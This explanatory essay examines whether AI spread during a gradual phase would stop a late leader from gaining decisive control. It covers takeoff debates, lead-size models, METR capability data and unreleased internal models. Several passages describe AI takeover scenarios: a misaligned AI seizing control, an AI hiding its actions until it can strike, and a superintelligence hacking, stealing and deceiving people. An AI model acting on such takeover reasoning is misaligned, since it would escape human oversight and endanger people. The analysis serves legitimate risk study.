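# Would AI that spread during a gradual phase stop a late leader from taking decisive control?

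## What is the argument that widely used AI would leave a late leader little chance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may improve at a fairly steady rate for some years and then speed up sharply, perhaps because AI systems take over AI research. The leader at that point could be a company, a state, a small group of people, or an AI system that pursues its own goals. Many writers on AI risk worry that this leader would pull ahead so fast that, for a time, nobody else could resist it.

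One reply to the worry is that AI would already be in wide use before the speed-up. Software firms would use it to find and fix flaws in their code, health agencies to detect outbreaks, governments to check what others tell them, and rival states to arm themselves. A leader who emerged after those years would face a world much harder to overpower than today's.

The *gradual phase* is the period in which AI improves steadily and moderately capable systems come into wide use. The *late acceleration* is the sharp speed-up in AI progress that follows, and the *late leader* is whoever is ahead when it begins. *Diffusion* is the spread of AI capability to many users, firms and states, and its adoption in their work. *Hardening* is any lasting change during the gradual phase that makes it more difficult for the leader to impose its will on everyone else. Examples include repairing a program, installing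 an air filter, passing a new law or better protecting a rival's missiles.

### A lead large enough to overpower everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of such a lead in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", meaning that it could overpower all opposition if it chose to. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* starts from this definition.

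A late leader might not choose to take decisive control even if it could. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, which Grace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that the United States may have been in this position just after it built the atomic bomb, and had refrained from using the bomb to dominate the world. Another reader doubted that the United States had ever been in this position, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it.

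Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends on whom the leader faces and when. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. For Sotala, it depends on whether an AI's skill at some form of attack exceeds humanity's ability to defend against it, so a small edge in one field, such as biological warfare, could suffice where attack is easy. This is why, in the argument from hardening, better defences mean that the leader needs more capability to reach the same position, even if nothing slows the leader down.

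A leader could have the advantage without using it. *Decisive action* is a step by which the leader imposes a lasting outcome on everyone else, from stopping rival AI projects to taking control of the world. The *window* is the period in which such action would probably succeed.

Some people hope that a well-meaning leader will use the opportunity to carry out a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), defines this as an event that secures a win for humanity or makes one far more likely. One example is an AI of limited scope that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. Another is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times human speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment for every day that passes. Advocates of such an act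 fear whoever comes second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, expects that if one careful developer holds back, a less careful one will soon build an AI that escapes control, so the danger would last until someone acted to end it.

Others see the window mainly as a threat. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and Yudkowsky's main opponent on this subject, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the hard power needed to restrict other people's computers would also let a laboratory dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see that power as a threat to their existence. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a forecaster of AI development, warned that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might be the one to take over. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he described a handful of company executives and a US president who align the AIs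 to themselves and answer to nobody.

Hardening would obstruct all of these leaders, including the well-meaning one. Christiano made this point early. According to Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, he argued that if progress is gradual, other actors will have AI nearly as good as the leader's, and a group that uses its own AI only in a restricted, cautious way will be unable to carry out any pivotal act.

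### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what comes before powerful AI

The argument grew out of a dispute about "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Christiano gave an early version in a comment in Grace's 2014 discussion. Christiano wrote that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the present world because the world is completely unprepared, but that it would be surprising if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible.

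Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of a thing than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the economy and military power, so the extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal.

Christiano also applied this to money and force. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world. And if the later AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, an earlier and cheaper one would have given its owner a large military advantage, which could have been used to seize the later project's assets. On this reasoning,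 a late leader would face competitors who already hold the profitable and powerful positions.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed a measure based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. He predicted that output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If Christiano is right, the world will spend several years in an economy unlike any in history before growth becomes explosive. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

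Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in September 2021, then argued with Christiano in a chat channel. He mainly expects economic growth to stay around 5% a year until the world suddenly ends. In his view, an earlier system may well have 95% of the final system's technology, but nothing guarantees that it will have even a tenth of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but have not built any part of a spaceship. Similarly, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

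Christiano responded to the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring out a large ability that had gone unused. AI developers do aim for usefulness, he argued, and would use such an ability as soon as they could reach it. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI *might* develop more smoothly than primates did.

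Yudkowsky made two other points that bear on hardening. First, useful AI could exist for years without changing much outside the laboratory, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when regulators and institutions account for most of the wait. Second, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, but a slight technical improvement may let it hide everything, which would give it reason to strike. He also denied that a rival's AI six months behind the leader's would have 95% of its powers.

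If Christiano is right about the years before very powerful AI, defenders will have both the tools and the time to use them. The argument needs this kind of gradual phase, and Yudkowsky thinks there will hardly be one.

### How a slow start can have a fast finish

Someone can expect a gradual phase without expecting a gradual end. Christiano's test is that a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling, and it puts no limit on how quickly things move afterwards.

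Growth at a constant rate can look sudden. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

The rate may also rise. In the 2021 exchange Christiano described a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. Perhaps six months later it doubles the speed again, then three months after that. If each interval is half the one before, the intervals following the first doubling add up to

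6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months,

so every later doubling, however many there are, would fit inside one year. Real bottlenecks would break the pattern at some point, but a gradualist can evidently believe in a very abrupt last stretch.

Yudkowsky's preferred comparison was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. A tiny change in a reactor's design can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average, the population shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

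Christiano also thought an abrupt takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

Issawiki calls the combined scenario a "soft-hard takeoff". It quotes Eric Drexler, a researcher on nanotechnology and AI, who thought that any fast takeoff would probably begin in a world already far along a slow one. The Issawiki notes suggest that even Christiano would expect a single winner if somebody dropped a highly advanced AI into the present world. Gradualists place their hope in the runners-up, whose AI would be almost as capable as the leader's. The runners-up could fight back to some extent and would soon reach the leader's current level, though the leader would have advanced further by then.

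### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

The argument reached a wider audience in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by 2027. In its darker ending, a single AI, Consensus-1, comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

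In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the scenario's fast pace for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own forecast of cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

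Buterin named several conditions for this. Physical security must be run by local authorities who are not puppets of the leading AI. The leader must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. Technology also has to spread, since defence becomes unrealistic if nobody even roughly keeps up with the leader. Buterin thinks people can still influence whether a leading AI could easily dispose of everyone else. He recommends making the world less vulnerable, which he calls "armor the sheep", and relying less on hunting down every threat.

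Buterin's argument differs from the argument from a gradual phase because his defenders do much of their work *during* the acceleration, with AI not far behind the leader's. Defenders in the gradual phase have to build beforehand, with much weaker AI, and hope that the results last. A longer gradual phase gives them more time, and Buterin agrees that the case is stronger the later superhuman AI arrives. He also calls the whole argument speculative.

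### Four premises and two conclusions

Put together from these sources, the argument needs four premises.

1. During the gradual phase, capable AI spreads widely, to rival states, firms and public bodies as well as to the eventual leader.
2. Those who have it put it to use in defence before the late acceleration.
3. The protection they build still works against the much stronger AI that the leader has after the acceleration.
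4. The leader's remaining advantage is then too small for decisive action to succeed.

Any of these premises could fail while the others held. One participant in Kokotajlo's 2025 discussion objected to Buterin that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so the defenders' technology would come from the systems they needed protection against. The first premise fails in that scenario because many people use AI, but the capability that matters has not spread. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected to the second premise by asking, if defensive AI reliably comes first, where is the AI that talks people out of the psychosis that other AIs have induced, and why did nobody build it beforehand?

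The third premise concerns how well protection holds up as attackers become more capable. Some protection may work against any attacker, and some may work only against attackers about as capable as the AI that helped to build it. In Christiano's version of the premise, earlier AI will have used up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that would let a newcomer grow explosively. The fourth premise concerns the size of the lead. In 2019, Kokotajlo used a simple model of projects that hoard their discoveries to argue that one project could get far enough ahead even if progress is gradual. A few months later, Kokotajlo found an important flaw in one of the key arguments. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* presents an improved version of the argument and a revised overall view.

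People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from these premises. The strong conclusion is that decisive action would not be likely to succeed at any point after the acceleration begins. Kokotajlo reports often hearing a similar claim, that no project should expect a decisive strategic advantage because others will always be only slightly weaker and will combine against the front-runner. The weak conclusion is that the leader would need longer, run a greater risk of discovery, or have to accept more destruction. If hardening cut the chance of success from nine in ten to six in ten, the weak conclusion would be true but the strong one would be false, because decisive action would still be likely to succeed.

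The weak conclusion also needs weaker premises. It can hold even if AI spreads unevenly and protections stop only some attacks, whereas the strong conclusion requires that the leader have no route to control that would probably succeed. Much of what Buterin says about biological attack supports only the weak conclusion. Buterin doesn't expect humans to win such a war cleanly, but argues that an AI already in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would at least partly fail might deter it.

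## How large a lead would the leader need once progress speeds up?

Hardening leaves a late leader with little chance only if the leader's remaining advantage is too small for decisive action to succeed. The *clock-time lead* measures that advantage as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, and the *capability gap* measures it as how much more the leader can do than the follower at a given moment. The distinction hardly matters while progress is steady, but when progress speeds up, a lead can shrink on one measure and hold or grow on the other. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument went wrong over a version of this distinction.

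### A 30-year lead, compressed

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) responded to the claim that rivals will always stay close behind the front-runner. People who make this claim often cite Christiano, who expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that forecast but argued that there would still be at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could take over the world if it chose to.

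Based on military history, Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier, with a probability of about 90%. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter planes in a dogfight against planes 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition. So a state that was 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could have conquered them. None did, because several great powers stayed close to the lead and kept one another in check.

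The lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If technology moves ten times as fast, 3 years bring as much change as 30 did before. At a hundred times the speed, the same change takes 0.3 years, or under four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

The historical evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Kokotajlo imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910, but its army needed fuel and munitions that the economy of 1910 might not have been able to supply. Better weapons alone also don't secure lasting control. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, when most of the serious weapons there came from a war that had ended in 1989, and still suffered a political defeat.

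Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how one project could get years ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. Suppose the public pool holds 1,000 ideas, the leader hoards 100 and the runner-up hoards 60. The leader then has 1,100 ideas to work with and the runner-up has 1,060. The leader is ahead of everybody even though others produced most of the ideas it uses. If having more ideas speeds up research, the leader also adds to its hoard faster than the runner-up, and its lead grows.

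This depends on secrecy, which Kokotajlo expected to hold up fairly well. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they should not become 10 to 100 times more frequent when research speeds up by that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy is much harder to seal than one company. Kokotajlo also did not think the need for revenue would force a leader to sell its discoveries, since investors and parent companies had funded unprofitable AI laboratories for years.

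In the scenario that Kokotajlo found plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration. One of them is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, which requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in that era. But at the 10 to 100 times assumed elsewhere in the essay, six months correspond to 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the 30-year mark.

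### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo retracts his original assumption that a project starting with a lead of 0.3 to 3 years had a reasonable chance of keeping it while everyone sped up. The toy model measures the lead in ideas, and the same number of ideas amounts to a shorter lead when ideas come faster. If a follower discovers 10 ideas a year, a hoard of 30 puts the leader 3 years ahead. At 100 ideas a year, the same hoard gives a lead of only 0.3 years, and the leader would need 300 ideas to stay 3 years ahead.

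The review illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, though the distance between them grows. This represents a race in which no project shares anything. Now suppose that a strong wind, representing published research, pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

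The retraction does not settle who wins, because the lead that a conqueror *needs* was also supposed to shrink. At 10 ideas a year, the 30-year requirement amounts to 300 ideas. A project with 30 hoarded ideas has a 3-year lead, a tenth of what it needs. Once everyone finds 100 ideas a year, the requirement falls to 3 years and the project's lead falls to 0.3 years, which is still a tenth. On these assumptions, acceleration alone brings the leader no closer to a decisive strategic advantage, and it has to hoard more ideas to close the gap.

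A reader made a similar point, suggesting that the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", called the model "a bit janky", and said that it would be good confirmation if someone showed that the years needed for conquest had fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas per year. Without such data, the proportional rule remains a conjecture.

Kokotajlo lists several things that help a front-runner extend its lead: it attracts talent and investment, gathers data from its users, and can lobby for rules that hold competitors back. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead. He also thought a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier accelerations, because he expected leaks and spying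 to speed up less than the technology. But he was no longer sure that this outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads as progress speeds up.

Another participant in that discussion suggested that an AI controlling resources worth more than half of the world's output could probably win by ordinary military force, which sets an upper limit on the lead required. A lower limit is harder to find, since conquistadors overthrew empires with fairly small advantages in technology.

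### When a fixed delay becomes a huge gap

A simple formula shows the danger on the other side. If capability doubles every T months, and a follower is L months behind, then

capability gap = 2^(L/T).

The exponent L/T is the number of doublings by which the follower trails. The table gives the gap for a rival 6 months behind and for defences that rely on AI 18 months behind the leader's. Two of the doubling times are measurements from recent years, and the one-month doubling time is a hypothetical value for a late acceleration.

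| Doubling time | 6 months behind | 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 262,000 times |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The gap also takes months to reach its full size. Suppose the leader's doubling time drops overnight from 3.6 months to 1, while the rival follows the same path six months behind. The gap is a factor of 3.2 at the start, about 9 after two months, and 64 only after six. The rival would therefore have some months to notice and respond.

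In the table, acceleration helps the leader enormously, which seems to contradict the retraction. The two differ in when the follower speeds up. If the faster pace reaches everybody on the same date, like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy, the gap stays at 3.2 and the six-month delay shrinks to about 1.7 months. If each project speeds up only when its own AI reaches the necessary level, like the two cars on the ramp, the follower remains six months behind and the gap grows to 64. AI that automates AI research would work in the second way as long as its owner keeps it private, and more like the first if everyone can use it.

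Finished defences fall behind more easily than rivals do. A rival can benefit from faster public research, but a repaired program or an installed sensor falls another month behind every month until somebody improves it. Physical equipment also takes longer to replace than software. A 32-fold gap would not necessarily defeat a particular defence, because some defences hardly depend on how capable the attacker is.

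In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin distinguished two cases by the shape of the growth curve. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead gains power relative to the others.

To illustrate the second case, suppose each project's growth rate is proportional to its capability. The leader starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, while the follower starts at 0.8 and grows at 8%. After five years they are at 2 and 1.3, after nine at 10 and 2.9, and after 9.9 at 100 and 3.8. The leader has gone from 1.25 times the follower's capability to 26 times, although the follower has stayed exactly two and a half years behind.

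Buterin's worst case is a single leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, a hundredfold increase in computing power or a better algorithm. Whoever found it could use it at once to find all the other improvements before anyone else, and take over. The size of any earlier lead would then matter little, and the discoverer need not have been the front-runner. Buterin's hope for defence, described earlier, depends on competitors staying close to one another, and he doubted they would in such an unpredictable race.

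### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and security tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

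Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, compared with 7 months in METR's older estimate. This raises yearly growth from a little over threefold to about tenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, had already put the pace at tenfold a year but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The November figure shows no such slowing yet.

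The doubling time also changed little under reanalysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in METR's human timings and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. One kind of error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the lag formula uses only the doubling time.

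The value of a doubling is harder to determine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that benchmarks may rank models correctly without showing how many times better one is than another. A small gain in score could reflect a large one in real ability, or the reverse. So "3.2 times" in the table means that the tasks are 3.2 times as long, not that the AI has 3.2 times the power to win a war or deceive a government.

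Some evidence suggests that practical ability grows more slowly than benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed, and the gap was growing. METR's own tests of judgment also suggest slower progress. Its staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A leader might therefore gain an enormous advantage in writing attack software while remaining only moderately ahead in strategy or politics, but that could still be enough if it could take control through software attacks.

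The other main finding on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up research at one company, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

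On the main measurement, Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are, so the difference need not mean that Anthropic was pulling away. METR also estimates, with great uncertainty, that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

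This puts the world in Buterin's second case, where growth outpaces any exponential, only if better AI speeds up research enough that each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any gain, but the shortage could still limit gains later.

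Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". There may be good safety reasons for that, but in Kokotajlo's model it counts as a project hoarding its ideas. Outsiders also learn about the acceleration late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay was long enough for about one more doubling.

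### If the best models stay inside the companies

The gradual phase helps defenders only while they can get good AI, and by late 2026 some people inside the leading companies wanted to stop releasing it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Those who favor withholding the models cite safety, since the companies have struggled to control the unreleased ones in tests. If the companies did withhold them, the people who protect hospitals, power grids and rival states would be working with older AI.

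A private model also helps its owner move faster. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. Productivity rose so much that the company moved some plans up by six months.

People who watch only public releases might not notice when the late acceleration begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump in capability with an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make the speed-up much harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz also quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users, which would let the companies do far more even with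 the same model.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. As progress speeds up, the same delay in release covers more of it, and the delay will probably also get longer. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, legal work and extra training that don't help a company's own research. New releases that threaten more jobs may provoke governments. And a company that expects to reach superintelligence first has less to gain from selling access to today's models. If Patel is right about this last point, it supports Kokotajlo's 2019 view that the need for revenue would not force a leader to share.

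If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month release delay makes internal models 1.8 times as capable as public ones. If the doubling time fell to one month and the delay grew to a year, internal models would be about 4,000 times as capable.

Withholding models and findings also weakens the case for retracting Kokotajlo's argument. Leads shrink in clock time because most progress comes from public models and findings that every developer can use. A leader that stops releasing its own can still use everyone else's, so it keeps more of its progress to itself. Competitors would continue their own research, and Chinese and open-weight developers are only some months behind. But if the leader's private AI drives the acceleration, competitors no longer speed up when the leader does.

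The effect would be milder if companies kept their models private but let outsiders use them through products for science or business, as some of Mills's sources favour. Defenders could then get some of the benefit, on terms set by the company. Patel proposes a stricter rule that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. This would make the leader's progress depend on diffusion and would also slow the acceleration. However, Patel would allow the public versions to refuse frontier AI research, so rival developers could not use them to catch up, though defenders could still use them to find flaws in their software.

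## Does protection against weaker AI carry over to stronger AI?

Even with access to the best public models, defenders would build most of their protection with AI from the gradual phase, then have to rely on that protection against AI from the late acceleration. The third premise of the argument from hardening is that the protection would still work. A repaired flaw stays repaired when attackers become smarter, but a smarter attacker may find another flaw that nobody had noticed.

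### Using up the free energy

*Free energy* means opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used or closed off. *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) includes profitable openings that no firm has taken, people whom a skilled manipulator could win over, and computer chips that nobody has hacked, secured or made expensive to rent. Undiscovered software flaws also count. Using one opportunity can make it easier to use others. For example, an AI that steals some chips can run more copies of itself, and those copies can try to steal more chips.

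Christiano used the idea in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* to argue that no single pivotal act is necessary. Aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by using up the free energy that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

Others have since extended the claim from aligned AI to any AI in wide use. One participant in an online discussion imagined a world where everyone has a team of AI agents that manage their money, guard them against hackers and research physics, biology and nanotechnology. In that world, the first fully general AI would find fewer shortcuts to power, because weaker AI would already have explored them. This version is closer to the argument from hardening, since it assumes only that AI spreads widely and that people use it in their own interest.

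Self-interest works well at removing the profitable kind of free energy. Once a firm has exploited a gap in prices or rented the idle chips, a newcomer finds less to take. Destructive opportunities don't disappear this way, because starting one pandemic doesn't prevent another. Somebody has to build a defence, which may be much harder than the attack. Byrnes notes that free energy also depends on motivation. Threatening the world with a bioweapon is an opportunity only for an AI that does not care about human welfare or norms.

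Defenders may also leave an opportunity for attack open even when their AI could close it. A government might not trust any AI to rebuild the computers that control its nuclear weapons. And if the only defence against hostile self-replicating machines were a swarm of friendly ones that crossed borders and damaged wildlife, few governments would release it in advance. Those concerns would not stop a hostile AI from releasing its own machines.

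### What a stronger AI could still find

Byrnes's main reply to Christiano is that the amount of free energy depends on the competence of whoever is trying to use it. A world with none left for a human or a moderately capable AI may still have a great deal for a *superintelligence*, an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

Byrnes imagines a gradual phase in which moderately capable AI runs on chips all over the world for five years. A superintelligence then appears, with abilities like those of a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes thinks the superintelligence could still crush or outbid all the weaker AI, which would have used up only the opportunities it was able to find.

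A gradualist might propose a few years of genius-level AI between moderately capable AI and superintelligence. Byrnes answers that at least one of the steps would still open up enough unexploited opportunities for whoever took it first to overpower everything that came before. Byrnes argues that the same would be true with five steps instead of three, and finds it implausible that progress will be gradual enough to matter.

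Whether progress is gradual enough depends on how large each step in capability is and how long it lasts. For illustration, suppose that a superintelligence is a million times as capable as the first widely used AI. If AI gets there in three equal steps, each multiplies capability by 100. With five steps the factor is about 16, and with twenty it is only 2. Twenty steps spread over ten years would give defenders six months at each level. Over two years, they would have about five weeks, which is too short to update most hospitals and power stations. Christiano's argument therefore requires many small steps and enough time at each, and a single step that is too large or too quick would be enough for Byrnes's. Nobody knows how much new free energy a doubling of capability would expose, and the amount probably differs between, say, hacking and persuasion.

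Byrnes imagines a single well-meaning AI that hacks into every data centre on Earth, secures or destroys the chips, and then deletes itself. But an AI able to do that would already have a decisive strategic advantage, and everyone would depend on it to use that advantage well. Hardening by many separate owners avoids this problem, if they can keep up.

### Could superintelligence arrive within two years of seeming irrelevant?

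Byrnes expects a very large step because of a view about the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units. Nobody knows how they work, but Byrnes thinks they run more or less one learning algorithm, which accounts for most of human intelligence. People invented farming, computers and rockets with this one brain design, which evolution had little time to change after humans split from chimpanzees. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" still to discover, and that language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, don't have it.

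Byrnes expects rapid progress once researchers find this new kind of AI. An AI of human ability might need only the computing power of one gaming graphics card, even to learn everything from scratch. Getting from the first results that look clearly relevant to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* assumes millions. Byrnes guesses that this would take zero to two calendar years. In 2025, Byrnes thought this kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

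On this view, society could spend a decade strengthening its defences with language models and then face a kind of AI it had never used. Byrnes also sees a dilemma for anyone who hopes to use the new AI for defence. If its design becomes public, many groups will race to superintelligence and leave no time for defensive work, but if it stays secret, most defenders won't have the AI.

Several readers disputed how sudden the change would be. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that a worse version of the new AI would come first, and that people would combine it with language models. Somebody with a large computing cluster would probably use the same ideas to automate much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Greenblatt gave only about a 3% chance that a small team would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence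 in under two weeks, with fewer than 32 high-end chips and before any better-resourced group. Greenblatt thought a smaller jump was more likely, with about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research. Such a jump could still make much of the defenders' work obsolete.

Another objection is that evolution works through small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that help on their own. Researchers who discovered some of these parts would then have a partly capable AI. But people who copy a finished design may get nothing for a long time. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece, for example, may find that it does not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but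 thinks that most of that period will pass before the AI does anything impressive enough to attract attention.

A third group of readers accepted a sudden superintelligence but doubted that it could act quickly in the physical world, because it would need factories, electricity and spare parts, and new technology takes time to test however clever the designer is. One critic thought that even technology that removed the need for supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Byrnes replied that a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money within weeks, break into most computers, and then get people to do the physical work by hiring, bribing, deceiving or threatening them. If the critic is right, defenders gain time even if they are less intelligent than the attacker, at least when the attacker must build things before it can win.

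In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain a convenience for researchers, like a good programming tool, and never to work as autonomous scientists. The research they did in 2026 counts against this part of Byrnes's case. METR estimates that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The figure is uncertain, but it is hard to reconcile with AI being only a convenience.

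That estimate doesn't refute the claim that language models lack something important. As an example of what they could not do, Byrnes gave founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. A founder needs good judgment, and METR's tests still found language models weak at some kinds of judgment. After a later review of how language models improve, Byrnes stood by the post.

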